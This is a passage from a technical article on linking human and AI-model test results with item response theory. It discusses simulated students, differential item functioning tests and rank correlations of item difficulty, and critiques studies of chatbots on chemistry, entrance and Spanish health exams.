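Another way to get variety is to tell an AI model what kind of student to imitate. Zhou and colleagues tried this with their 15 fraction-subtraction questions. They broke the subject into five skills, such as borrowing from the whole number, which gives 32 possible combinations of mastered and unmastered skills. In each prompt, they described one combination in plain language and asked the model to predict the exact answers a student with that combination would give.

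One study compared three conditions, each with 536 simulated students to match the 536 real ones. The first used a prompt that mentioned only a typical student. The second used skill profiles drawn at random, and the third used profiles drawn in the proportions estimated from the real students. The real students produced 267 distinct patterns of right and wrong answers.

| AI model | Patterns, typical student | Patterns, random profiles | Patterns, realistic profiles |
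|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, reasoning off | 2 | 103 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, reasoning on | 3 | 52 | 33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 133 | 56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning off | 75 | 98 | 94 |

Without profiles, 98% of the runs of Gemini 3.0 Flash with reasoning off had the same response pattern, so 536 rows held little more information than one. Profiles also improved the difficulty estimates. With reasoning on, the rank correlation between the same model's estimates and the human difficulties rose from 0.24 without profiles to 0.86 with random profiles and 0.90 with realistic ones. The typical error fell from 6.31 to 1.30 with random profiles and 0.90 with realistic ones.

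The last of those figures is an upper bound on what realistic profiles can add, because Zhou and colleagues took the proportions from the same students they compared the results with. The questions are also public and much studied, so the AI models may have seen them in training. Vaguer instructions seem to work less well. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which telling an AI model to answer as a student with a given θ had almost no effect unless the researchers trained the model for the task.

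Simulated students could save money on pilot tests, but they are the wrong respondents for a joint scale of people and AI models. Their profiles hide the AI model's own ability, which the scale is supposed to measure. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, that ability only limited how high the model could score. Qwen 3.5 27B scored about as well as an average student even when the profile listed all five skills as mastered.

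### Adding weaker and older models

Distinct AI models are closer to real test-takers, and including weak ones widens the range of ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* uses such a sample of 192 language models. Researchers have also created variety by training many models on reduced or partly corrupted data.

Weak models help to calibrate easy and moderate items, including the anchors, but add very little on the hardest ones. Suppose that, under the Rasch model, six AI models each have a 50% chance of solving a problem and 194 others each have a 0.2% chance. If the abilities are known, the standard error of the problem's difficulty is 0.82 logits with the best six alone and 0.73 with all 200. The useful sample size for problems that only the newest systems solve is therefore the number of independent systems near the frontier.

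Item difficulty may also differ between weak and strong models. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* reports that the answer probabilities of its 18 AI models resembled each other much more than they resembled people's results. IRT predicts some resemblance, since any test-taker should do worse on harder items. But models of similar size from different families tended to be more alike than models of different sizes, so difficulties estimated mainly from small models may not hold for large ones.

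### Using probabilities instead of right-or-wrong scores

Some AI models make available the probability they give to each answer option. Takayama and Shimizu use the probability of the correct option, $q$, as a fractional score. In place of the usual log-likelihood of a right or wrong answer, each response contributes

$$q\log P_j(\theta)+(1-q)\log\bigl(1-P_j(\theta)\bigr).$$

A fractional score $q$ lies between 0 and 1, so $q^2$ is never larger than $q$. The variance of $q$ is therefore at most $P_j(1-P_j)$, the variance of a right-or-wrong score with the same expected value $P_j$.

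In their simulations, the errors in the item estimates fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of distinct respondents, for both right-or-wrong scores and probabilities, but they started lower with probabilities. Adding 50 respondents with probabilities to 100 with right-or-wrong scores made the estimates slightly more precise than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong scores. But adding respondents with right-or-wrong scores, which are noisier, to 100 with probabilities at first made the estimates worse, because the method gives every observation equal weight.

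The gain is probably smaller with real AI models. In the simulations, any departure from the item's curve was random noise that changed with each attempt, so precise measurement removed it. A real model may have a lasting weakness on a particular item, and knowing its exact probability doesn't remove that weakness. In the earlier example, perfect knowledge of six chatbots' probabilities gives the same 7.5 effective respondents as unlimited runs.

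Probabilities are also unavailable for many of the strongest systems. Some developers don't release them, and a system that reasons before answering has no single next-word probability that corresponds to its final answer. Scoring some models by probability and others as right or wrong shifts their scores relative to each other. An AI model that gives 40% to the correct option and 20% to each of the other three gets a fractional score of 0.4, but a right-or-wrong score of 1 if it always picks its most probable option. For the 22 AI models that appeared on both MMLU leaderboards, Takayama and Shimizu found that replacing probabilities with the top choice removed much of the difference in average scores.

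Researchers who want AI probabilities to look like the spread of human answers often use temperature scaling. If $z_k$ is the model's raw score for option $k$, the adjusted probability is

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l/T}}.$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities more even. At $T = 3$, for instance, a 98% probability for one of four options becomes 64% if the other three are equally likely.

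The study of 18 AI models compared their answer probabilities with people's answers on 549 NAEP questions in reading, history and economics and 504 Cambridge reading questions for learners of English. For each model and group of questions, the researchers chose the temperature that best matched the human answers. They evaluated the match on the same questions, so the results are a best case, but the match was still poor. It was closest on the easiest Cambridge questions, where the correlation between a model's probability of a correct answer and the proportion of people who answered correctly ranged from 0.32 to 0.56. On some fourth-grade history questions, several models were significantly more confident on the questions that people found harder.

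Few of the models matched the human answers better than a baseline that gave the correct option the same probability on every question. Using a single temperature for all questions can make a model less certain overall, but it can't correct a wrong ranking of the questions by difficulty.

### Choosing the models that agree with people

Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, chose their AI respondents by comparing them with people. They assigned numerical difficulties to problems in six datasets. They had no human results for three, GSM8K (school maths word problems), ARC (science questions) and Winogrande (common-sense reasoning), so they used a leaderboard with results from thousands of language models. For each of these three, they searched step by step for a subset of the models whose average accuracy ranked the problems as closely as possible to human judgments.

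Those judgments came from 50 university students, who saw pairs of problems and said which was harder. Each dataset had 100 pairs, and a majority vote of five students decided each pair. The students didn't have to solve the problems, so the votes measure how hard the problems look. Ding and colleagues then calibrated the items and left out pairs whose estimated difficulties were too close to separate. For the remaining pairs, the estimated difficulties agreed with the votes 94% of the time on GSM8K, 74% on ARC and 73% on Winogrande.

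These figures are presented as a check on the difficulties, but the votes appear to be the same ones used to choose the models. Selection alone can produce substantial agreement. If 1,000 AI models ranked 100 pairs at random, they would agree with people on about 50 pairs on average, but the best would typically agree on about 66. Searching over combinations of models can raise agreement further. The 94% on GSM8K is probably too high to result from selection alone, but the other two figures are harder to interpret. Choosing the models using half of the pairs and testing them on the rest would give a fairer estimate.

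Discarding AI models that disagree with people is worse for a joint scale than having a small sample. Researchers judge whether anchor items work alike in both groups partly by how well the item difficulties for people and models agree. After this selection, the anchors will look sound even if they are not, and the link may fail for every excluded model.

### Giving both groups the same test

Even with a good sample of AI models, the rows are comparable only if people and models took the test under similar conditions. Ding and colleagues' other three datasets have difficulties based on human results, and in two of them the conditions differed. The AMC, an American school mathematics contest, is multiple-choice, but the researchers removed the answer options before giving the problems to AI models, so only people could guess or work backwards from the options. On the chess puzzles, the models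 had the advantage because their prompt included evaluations from a chess engine.

The number of attempts can matter even more, for example when an AI model gets ten independent attempts at each item and a checker accepts any correct one.

| Chance on one attempt | Chance within ten attempts | Apparent gain in ability (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 2.5 |
| 20% | 89% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 6.9 |

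The gain is larger on easier items, so if people had one attempt, $B$ could not absorb it as a constant. The gain would also stretch the AI scale and distort $A$.

Time limits and tools also affect some items more than others. People who run out of time miss the last items on a test, which makes those items look harder than they are, while an AI model may have no such limit. A calculator helps with arithmetic but not with a proof. Researchers therefore can't fix either problem by adding the same correction to every item.

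The AI models in the NAEP study could only read text, so the researchers replaced pictures with written descriptions and dropped questions that were then unanswerable. History and economics questions had more images than reading questions, and the researchers suggest this is one reason the AI models' results matched people's less well in those subjects.

Prior exposure is the hardest condition to match. Items with good human data are often old and public, so AI models may have seen them in training, while most of the people who sat the test were seeing them for the first time. If exposure makes these anchor items easier for AI models, linking will overestimate the models' abilities. It will also overestimate the difficulty of any new problem that only AI models have attempted, because that difficulty is estimated relative to the models' abilities. Secure, unpublished anchor items would avoid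 this, but researchers would have to collect new human answers to them.

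## Finding items that favour people or models

Prior exposure, a missing picture or a time limit can make an item easier for people than for equally able AI models, or the reverse. Researchers look for such items with differential item functioning (DIF) tests, which psychometricians developed to check exams for bias between groups of people, such as men and women. Here, people are the reference group, which provides the baseline, and AI models are the focal group, which is compared with it.

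The comparison has to be between test-takers of equal ability, and matching on background isn't enough. Song and Hong compared real and simulated Koreans of the same age group and education, and the simulated people had higher average totals in 15 of 16 comparisons. Those totals can't show how much of the gap comes from a difference in ability (impact) and how much comes from items that favour one group at equal ability (DIF).

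Researchers can't observe ability directly, so they need a substitute. Martinková, Drabinová and colleagues (2017), in *Checking Equity*, explain that some DIF tests match people on their total score, while others use IRT to estimate ability along with the item values. The IRT-based tests are more precise but need larger samples, and the three-parameter version needs more than 500 test-takers in each group.

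### Matching on the test score

The Mantel-Haenszel method sorts test-takers into bands by their score on the test. For one item, let $A_k$ and $B_k$ be the numbers of people in band $k$ who get it right and wrong, and let $C_k$ and $D_k$ be the same counts for AI models. With $N_k$ test-takers in the band, the common odds ratio is

$$\alpha_{MH}=\frac{\sum_k A_kD_k/N_k}{\sum_k B_kC_k/N_k}.$$

An item shows no DIF if $\alpha_{MH}$ is 1, favours people if it is above 1, and favours AI models if it is below 1. Under the Rasch model, the logarithm of $\alpha_{MH}$ estimates how many logits harder the item is for AI models than for equally able people.

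In this invented example, 500 people and 100 AI models answer one item.

| Score band | People right | People wrong | AI models right | AI models wrong | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 120 | 180 | 2 | 8 | 2.67 |
| Middle | 90 | 60 | 4 | 6 | 2.25 |
| High | 40 | 10 | 52 | 28 | 2.15 |

AI models get the item right 58% of the time and people 50%, so the item seems to favour AI models. But people do better in every band. The AI models lead overall only because 80 of the 100 are in the top band, compared with 50 of the 500 people. The formula gives

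$$\alpha_{MH}=\frac{960/310+540/160+1120/130}{360/310+240/160+520/130}=\frac{15.09}{6.66}=2.26,$$

so at equal scores people have more than twice the odds of success. The item is about 0.82 logits harder for AI models.

To check whether chance could explain this, one compares the 250 people who got the item right with the number expected if group made no difference. In each band the expected number is $E_k=(A_k+B_k)(A_k+C_k)/N_k$, which adds up to 241.6. If $V_k$ is the variance of $A_k$ under the same assumption, the test statistic is

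$$\chi^2=\frac{\bigl(|\sum_k A_k-\sum_k E_k|-\tfrac12\bigr)^2}{\sum_k V_k}=5.7,$$

which chance alone would exceed about 1.7% of the time.

In a large sample even a trivial difference is statistically significant, so researchers also look at the size of the odds ratio. A common rule calls DIF moderate when the odds differ by a factor of 1.5 and large when they differ by a factor of 2. Testing 40 items at the 5% level would also produce about two false flags even if no item had DIF. Martinková and colleagues recommend the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of flags that are false.

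### When the advantage changes with ability

Mantel-Haenszel works well for uniform DIF, where one group has the same advantage at every ability. If AI models do better than people in the low bands and worse in the high ones, the differences can cancel and leave an odds ratio near 1. Logistic regression can detect this kind of DIF, called non-uniform. For one item it fits

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\beta_0+\beta_1R+\beta_2G+\beta_3RG,$$

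where $R$ is the matching score and $G$ is 0 for people and 1 for AI models. At score $R$ the AI models' advantage in log-odds is $\beta_2+\beta_3R$. With $\beta_2=-2$ and $\beta_3=0.2$, for example, AI models are 1 logit behind at a score of 5, level at 10 and 1 logit ahead at 15.

Researchers first fit the formula with the score alone, then add the group term $\beta_2$, and then add the interaction $\beta_3$. If the group term improves the fit significantly, the item has uniform DIF. If the interaction improves it further, the DIF is non-uniform.

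Whether DIF is uniform affects what a joint scale can still do. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) separates strong measurement invariance from a weaker form called metric invariance, in which items relate to the trait equally steeply in both groups but can have different baselines. Uniform DIF leaves metric invariance intact. If only metric invariance holds, the discriminations can still determine the link constant $A$, but they can't determine $B$, which measures how far apart people and AI models are. Non-uniform DIF undermines the estimates of both constants.

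### Fitting the item twice

Mantel-Haenszel and logistic regression both use an observed score in place of ability. The IRT likelihood-ratio test instead uses the multiple-group model from concurrent calibration, in which people and AI models have separate ability distributions. One fit gives the item under test the same values in both groups. A second fit lets those values differ, while the other items stay equal across groups and keep them on one scale. If the two log-likelihoods are $\ell_{\text{equal}}$ and $\ell_{\text{free}}$, the statistic is

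$$G^2=2\,(\ell_{\text{free}}-\ell_{\text{equal}}).$$

If an item has no differential item functioning (DIF), the test statistic follows a chi-square distribution. Its degrees of freedom equal the number of extra parameters, which is one for a Rasch item and two for a two-parameter item. Letting only the item's difficulty differ between people and models tests for uniform DIF. Letting its discrimination differ as well tests for non-uniform DIF.

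In the earlier example, 80% of 900 people and 40% of 100 AI models solve an item, and all of them have θ = 0. A single difficulty predicts a 76% success rate for both groups and gives a log-likelihood of −551.1. Separate difficulties raise it to −517.7, so $G^2$ is about 67, far above the 5% cut-off of 3.84. The weak point is the assumption about the other items, because researchers have to choose anchors before they know which items have DIF.

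In their basic form, all three tests compare two groups, so AI models with quite different strengths have to form one focal group. For the two-parameter model, *Detecting Differential Item Functioning across Multiple Groups Using Group Pairwise Penalty* (2025) offers an alternative that penalises differences in item values between every pair of groups. Similar existing methods also give each group its own item values but shrink them towards those of one reference group, so the results depend on which group is the reference. The pairwise penalty removes that dependence. A method like this could distinguish an item that is unusually hard for all AI models from one that is unusually hard for only one model family.

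### Six chatbots on two exams

*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence on DIF between people and AI models. Strugatski and Alexandron, who both worked on this study, had earlier used the same two tests to look for whole answer patterns that don't fit. The new study keeps the 22 chemistry questions and 931 students, but for the entrance exam it uses 40 quantitative questions instead of 20, answered by more than 4,800 test-takers.

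The chatbots were GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Zeinfeld and colleagues attached each test as a PDF and asked for a list of final answers, repeating this 20 times per chatbot in separate sessions. They counted skipped questions as wrong. They then reduced whichever group was too large to get about one chatbot run for every ten people. The success rates they report for chemistry fit 96 runs rather than the full 120.

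They matched people and chatbots on the rest score, the number of correct answers to all the other items, and removed people whose scores fell in ranges with no chatbots. For the Mantel-Haenszel test, they divided the rest scores into at most four bands. They flagged an item if the result was significant at the 5% level and the odds of a correct answer differed by a factor of at least 1.5.

With logistic regression, they flagged an item only if the group or interaction term was significant and McFadden's $R^2$ rose by at least 0.035. This $R^2$ is 1 minus the ratio of the fitted model's log-likelihood to that of a model that gives everyone the same chance of answering the item correctly.

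| Items flagged | Entrance exam (40 items) | Chemistry (22 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Mantel-Haenszel | 29 | 17 |
| Logistic regression | 10 | 10 |
| Non-uniform DIF, among those 10 | 7 | 3 |

Logistic regression flagged far fewer items, but much of the difference probably comes from the thresholds. Chatbots make up only about one-eleventh of the sample, so even a large gap between chatbots and people adds little to $R^2$. If half of the people solved an item, whatever their rest score, chatbots would have to solve it about 86% of the time, or have roughly six times the odds people do, for $R^2$ to rise by 0.035. Mantel-Haenszel could flag the same item when the chatbots' odds were only 1.5 times as high as people's.

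Both methods missed chemistry item 20, which looks like one of the clearest cases. Chatbots answered it correctly every time and students 55% of the time. A rough calculation from these rates gives an increase in $R^2$ of about 0.08, more than twice the threshold. The methods probably missed it because, with no wrong chatbot answers, the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is 0 and the best-fitting group term in the regression is infinite, so software may return an error or no result. An automatic DIF screen should therefore list any item that one group always gets right or always gets wrong, because such items may be the most lopsided.

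### Labels that point in opposite directions

Each flagged item has a label showing whether it favours chatbots or people. The published labels conflict on all ten chemistry items that both methods flagged.

| Chemistry item | Students correct | Chatbots correct | Favoured group, logistic regression | Favoured group, Mantel-Haenszel as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.1% | 80.2% | Students | Chatbots |
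| 6 | 91.8% | 47.9% | Students | Chatbots |
| 7 | 96.8% | 66.7% | Students | Chatbots |
| 12 | 56.3% | 86.5% | Chatbots | Students |
| 14 | 82.7% | 45.8% | Students | Chatbots |
| 15 | 78.3% | 36.5% | Students | Chatbots |
| 16 | 42.9% | 91.7% | Chatbots | Students |
| 17 | 48.4% | 97.9% | Chatbots | Students |
| 19 | 37.4% | 80.2% | Chatbots | Students |
| 22 | 65.8% | 24.0% | Students | Chatbots |

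The other seven chemistry items that Mantel-Haenszel flagged also have labels that contradict the raw success rates. On the entrance exam, the two methods again disagree on all ten items that both flagged.

Zeinfeld and colleagues present items 6 and 7 as cases where matching on ability reveals a chatbot advantage that raw averages hide. Such reversals can happen, as in the invented example, but only when the groups differ greatly in overall ability. Here the averages were close, at 71% for students and 76% for chatbots. Because the chatbots did slightly better overall, matching should make their deficit on item 6 look larger, not turn it into an advantage.

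The most plausible explanation is that the Mantel-Haenszel labels are reversed. Swapping the reference and focal groups turns an odds ratio of 3 into one-third, which would produce this pattern. The logistic-regression labels agree with the raw success rates on all ten chemistry items, so they are more trustworthy. Correcting the Mantel-Haenszel labels doesn't change how many items the method flagged, but it removes the apparent contradiction between the methods, which Zeinfeld and colleagues gave as their reason for checking for false positives.

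### Placebo tests

To estimate the false-positive rate, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with randomly chosen people and ran both methods again. Any DIF that appears between two random groups of people is a false positive. They built 50 of these placebo datasets for each test.

Adding up Zeinfeld and colleagues' counts gives a Mantel-Haenszel false-positive rate of about 3.4% per item on the entrance exam and 2.5% in chemistry. Logistic regression had no false positives on the exam and a rate of about 3% in chemistry. Zeinfeld and colleagues conclude that Mantel-Haenszel is too noisy to use alone, partly because its rate reached 8 to 10% for some items. But if every exam item had a 3.4% chance of a false flag, about one item in 40 would collect five or more flags in 50 datasets by luck, and two items did. At these rates Mantel-Haenszel would wrongly flag one or two exam items,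 so sampling noise can't explain why it flagged 29.

In chemistry, nearly all the false positives from logistic regression came from items 5, 9 and 10, which had false positive rates between 16% and 22%. Students' success on these items was only weakly related to their scores on the other items. The item-total correlations were 0.11, 0.08 and 0.04, below a common minimum of 0.20. Zeinfeld and colleagues therefore recommend using logistic regression only on items with a correlation of at least 0.20, which removes item 5 from the ten flagged chemistry items.

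The filter is sensible, since an item that barely relates to the rest of the test is poor evidence of a difference between groups. But the evidence for the filter comes from only three items, all of them very easy. All but one of the false positives from logistic regression were on the six easiest chemistry items, and the exception was on item 14. This may be partly because the $R^2$ threshold is easier to pass on easy items. With 660 test-takers, an increase of 0.035 requires a log-likelihood gain of about 16 on an item that half of them solve, but only about 6 on one that 92% solve. A threshold on the odds ratio wouldn't become easier to pass in this way.

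The placebo test also can't detect the problem most specific to AI models, which is that 20 runs of one chatbot give nearly identical answers, while randomly chosen people answer independently. A tougher placebo would take six people and copy each person's answers 20 times. Suppose the six are equally able, and half of all people at that ability solve a certain item. The success rate among the 120 rows matches the population's only if exactly three of the six solve it, which happens 31% of the time. Otherwise the odds of success differ from the population's by a factor of at least 2, and Mantel-Haenszel would flag the item.

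It would therefore flag 69% of such items even though all six test-takers are human. The real rates were 73% on the exam and 77% in chemistry. Much of the DIF is probably genuine for these six chatbots, because real runs vary more than exact copies do and some of the chemistry gaps are very large. The study gives much weaker evidence about how AI models in general would do on the same items.

### What the flagged items have in common

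Two chemistry experts examined the items that logistic regression had flagged, first separately and then together. One leads the national team that analyses the final chemistry exams each year. Their published account covers eight of the ten items.

| Item | Favoured group | The experts' account |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Chatbots | Students often think table salt consists of atoms, while the chatbots correctly treated it as ions |
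| 16 | Chatbots | Tracking the amount dissolved, the volume and the concentration through several steps |
| 17 | Chatbots | Applying conservation of mass to the whole experiment rather than to the metal alone |
| 19 | Chatbots | Following rules to find what is oxidised and what is reduced |
| 6, 7 | Students | Reading diagrams that leave out solvent molecules, or matching letter labels to pictures of solutions |
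| 14 | Students | Seeing that a stated volume per mole applies only to gases, then calculating in several stages |
| 15 | Students | Seeing that "measured under the same conditions" allows volumes to stand for amounts of gas |

Some of this is persuasive, especially the trouble with images, since the students' lead on items 6 and 7 is large. The items about common misconceptions also suggest that DIF can arise from the answer options. A wrong option that tempts students makes a question harder for them but has little effect on a chatbot that doesn't share the misconception. The same question with different options might show no DIF. Zeinfeld and colleagues note that other research has found moderate agreement between language models' mistakes and students' mistakes, so chatbots may not always avoid these wrong options.

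The explanation based on long calculations is less convincing. The experts say that multi-step work disadvantages chatbots on items 14 and 15, but item 16 also requires several dependent steps and strongly favours chatbots. Asking for only the final answers may matter more than the number of steps. The experts also say that an error on item 14 can carry over to item 15. If so, the two items aren't locally independent and should count as less than two pieces of evidence.

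The experts knew which group each flagged item favoured before they analysed it, and they didn't examine unflagged items for comparison. Someone who already knows that a question with a diagram is hard for chatbots can easily find a reason why. A better check would ask experts to look at all the items and predict which group each one favours, without seeing the results.

Work on human groups suggests this would be hard. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, trained language models to predict DIF from the text of 42,180 school test items in English and mathematics. The predictions explained between 4% and 32% of the variation in DIF, depending on which groups were compared. Many of the words associated with DIF reflected minor topics that the test was meant to cover, rather than irrelevant wording that a reviewer might remove. They suggest this is why expert reviews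 of flagged items are often inconclusive.

An item with DIF can still be worth keeping. Martinková and colleagues describe a Czech medical admissions exam in which women did better than equally able men on a question about childhood illnesses. The faculty kept it because doctors need to know about those illnesses. Similarly, reading diagrams may be a proper part of chemistry, so a chemistry exam could reasonably keep items 6 and 7. They are still a problem for a joint scale, because neither has a single difficulty that is right for both students and chatbots.

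### Old chatbots, new chatbots and a biased matching score

The six chatbots form two clusters of ability, with the three older ones well below the three newer ones, which makes non-uniform DIF hard to interpret. At low rest scores, the regression compares people mostly with GPT-4o and its contemporaries, and at high rest scores mostly with GPT-5.2 and its contemporaries. If the chatbots' advantage appears to change with ability, the cause could be a difference between generations, such as better image reading in the newer chatbots. Seven of the ten items that logistic regression flagged on the entrance exam have non-uniform DIF, so this problem could affect most of the flagged items.

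Zeinfeld and colleagues say they also checked the method on the older chatbots alone. The placebo groups contained 60 people, the same as the number of runs from three chatbots, so the published false-positive rates may describe that smaller analysis better than the main one.

The newer chatbots may also have seen some of the items in training. If they had seen all of them, they would appear more able overall, but if they had seen only some, those items would appear to favour chatbots. Zeinfeld and colleagues acknowledge this risk. A DIF test alone can't show whether chatbots do better on an item because of familiarity or skill.

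Matching on the rest score also has problems. Under the Rasch model, people and AI models with the same total score have the same chance of answering an item without DIF correctly, as long as the total includes that item. This is only approximately true for the rest score, because members of the abler group tend to have higher true ability at the same rest score. If the groups' averages are 1 logit apart and 75% of the variance in rest scores within each group reflects true ability, about 0.25 logits of the gap remains after matching. In chemistry, the groups' averages were close enough for this to matter little. Dividing the scores into only four bands is a greater concern. If the chatbots in a band are 0.5 logits abler than the people in it, an item without DIF will have an odds ratio of 0.61 there, which is enough to pass the threshold for moderate DIF.

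A matching score that contains items with DIF is itself biased. Suppose that 7 of the 21 other items are 1.5 logits easier for AI models than for equally able people, and the other 14 are fair. An AI model with about 0.5 logits less ability than a person can then reach the same rest score. On a fair item, people with that rest score will have about 1.65 times the model's odds of success, so a DIF test will flag the item as favouring people. For the same reason, if every item were 1 logit easier for AI models, DIF tests would flag nothing, and the whole advantage would count as ability.

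Test developers often deal with this by removing flagged items from the matching score and repeating the analysis. In chemistry, removing the items flagged by Mantel-Haenszel would leave only items 4, 8, 9, 10 and 20, which is far too little to match on. Items 9 and 10 barely relate to the rest of the test, almost everyone solves item 8, and item 20 has the 45-point gap that neither method flagged.

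Trimming the data to scores where people and chatbots overlap is necessary, but it limits how far the results apply. If a new AI model scores close to 100% on every run, only the very best students remain for comparison. A longer or harder test would restore some overlap, as long as enough people could still answer its questions.

### Evidence from other groups

Zeinfeld and colleagues believe their study is the first to apply DIF tests to chatbots, and no later study seems to have repeated the comparison with other people and AI models. Researchers have since applied DIF tests to data from AI models alone, which is easier to collect. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares models' results on the same questions in English and in other languages. On MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages, an average of 48% of items had significant DIF relative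 to English, and difficulties shifted by an average of 1.14 logits. On MMLU, the figures were 32% and 1.50 logits.

The rates varied widely between languages, ranging on MMLU from 21% to 69%, with Swahili the highest. Across both benchmarks, the average shift corresponded to a change of about 22 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer when ability equals the item's difficulty. Among the flagged items, the change was about 38 points.

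These shifts came from changing the language of questions given to AI models. Comparing people with AI models changes the kind of test-taker, and often the wording or format of the questions too. The language results therefore give little reason to expect most items to be equally difficult for both groups, even on a test with no pictures.

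## How far people and models agree on which items are hard

DIF tests examine one item at a time. Researchers can also check across a whole test whether the same items are hard for people and AI models. They usually rank the items by facility in each group and calculate Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 if the two orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Because ρ depends only on order, researchers don't need to link the two scales first.

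Under the Rasch model, a harder item has a lower facility in every group. If people and AI models shared one set of difficulties, perfect measurement would therefore give ρ = 1. But ρ = 1 wouldn't prove measurement invariance, because the order of the items would stay the same even if every item were 1 logit easier for AI models than for equally able people.

### Why one true scale can give a low correlation

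AI models now solve most of the items on many human tests, and the items that all of them solve tie for easiest. Suppose the $k$th group of tied items makes up a share $t_k$ of a long test, and the AI order otherwise matches the human one. The highest possible correlation is then

$$\rho_{\max}=\sqrt{1-\sum_k t_k^3}.$$

If half the items tie at the top and the rest have different ranks, the limit is 0.94. It falls to 0.70 if 80% tie and to 0.38 if 95% tie.

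Noise lowers the correlation further. The reliability of a set of facilities is the share of their variance that would reappear with a new sample of test-takers. If $R_h$ and $R_m$ are the reliabilities for people and AI models, noise multiplies an ordinary correlation by about $\sqrt{R_hR_m}$. If reliability is 0.95 for a large human sample and 0.6 for a small set of AI models, perfect agreement would produce a correlation of about 0.75.

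Differences in discrimination can even reverse the difficulty order of two items that have no DIF. Suppose item X has $a$ = 0.5 and $b$ = 0, and item Y has $a$ = 2 and $b$ = 1. People at θ = 0 solve X 50% of the time and Y 12% of the time. AI models at θ = 3 solve X 82% of the time and Y 98% of the time. Y is harder for people and X is harder for AI models, although each item has the same curve for both groups.

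A low ρ is therefore evidence against a shared scale only if it is lower than the ρ that a shared scale would produce on the same test.

### Four Spanish health exams

*Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. Each question has four options. The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They ran GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort, which made six model versions, and gave each version both a neutral and an "expert" prompt. Each of the 12 resulting configurations took the exams once.

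The 12 AI configurations answered between 85.2% and 94.8% of the 839 valid questions correctly. Of these questions, 828 had both a human facility value and an answer from every configuration. All 12 configurations were correct on 668 of them (80.7%). The rank correlation between human and AI facility was 0.40 (95% interval 0.34 to 0.45).

| Exam | Paired items | Human facility | AI facility | ρ | 95% interval |
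|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 203 | 67.7% | 95.9% | 0.30 | 0.17 to 0.42 |
| Nursing | 210 | 61.7% | 92.9% | 0.38 | 0.26 to 0.49 |
| Psychology | 209 | 55.2% | 89.8% | 0.49 | 0.38 to 0.59 |
| Pharmacy | 206 | 65.6% | 94.6% | 0.38 | 0.26 to 0.49 |
| All four | 828 | 62.5% | 93.2% | 0.40 | 0.34 to 0.45 |

The correlation is highest in psychology, where AI models made the most mistakes, and lowest in medicine, where they made the fewest. A ceiling effect would produce this pattern, although the differences between exams could also be chance. Combining the four exams' correlations gives 0.39, so the overall figure doesn't come from mixing exams. With other choices of configurations, the correlation ranged from 0.31 (GPT-5.2 alone) to 0.40.

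With 80.7% of items tied at the top, ρ can be at most about 0.69, by the formula above. To find out how much of the remaining gap could be due to noise, García-Hidalgo and colleagues simulated a single shared scale. They set each item's difficulty from its human facility and gave the AI models the same advantage, in logits, on every item, chosen so that the average AI facility matched the real one. They then generated right and wrong answers from the Rasch model and calculated ρ, 2,000 times over.

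The simulated correlations averaged 0.63, and 95% of them fell between 0.59 and 0.66. None was as low as 0.40. The simulation predicted that all 12 configurations would solve about 51 items that fewer than half of people would solve. The real exams had 147 such items. No item was both easy for people (a facility of at least 80%) and hard for AI models (below 50%), but the simulation also predicted that, so it isn't evidence of a difference between the groups.

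García-Hidalgo and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they changed the discrimination to 1.7, added a guessing floor of 0.25, did both, or moved the AI advantage up or down by as much as 1 logit. These variants appear to give every item the same discrimination and floor. If so, the results don't rule out a single scale on which items differ in discrimination and some of their curves cross, as those of items X and Y do. García-Hidalgo and colleagues say the simulation rules out one specific model but not every account with a single ability.

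The 12 configurations also aren't 12 independent test-takers, which could matter even more. A rough reconstruction shows the size of the problem. Suppose the log-odds of human success vary normally across items with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 1.25, which gives about the right average facility. Suppose also that AI models have a 2.5-logit advantage on every item.

| Result | 12 independent respondents | 4 independent respondents | Real exams |
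|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | about 0.64 | about 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Items that all respondents solve | about 55% | about 78% | 80.7% |
| Of these, items that fewer than half of people solve | about 45 | about 130 | 147 |

Both reconstructed columns assume one scale and a uniform advantage. The first treats the configurations as independent and comes close to the published predictions of 0.63 and 51, which suggests that the original simulation also treated them as independent. The second treats all configurations of one model as exact copies. Real configurations differ a little, but the exam results are much closer to the second column.

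Most of the gap between 0.63 and 0.40 could therefore come from the individual strengths and weaknesses of four models. The shared scale would still fit those models poorly, but this possibility makes the result much weaker evidence that the order of item difficulty differs between people and AI models in general. Testing that would take many unrelated models that still make a fair number of mistakes.

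Missing images probably lowered the agreement as well. The AI models received the images for the medical exam but not for the nursing and pharmacy exams. The 24 paired items with missing images make up 3% of the total but account for about 12% of the AI errors.

### Other tests and other models

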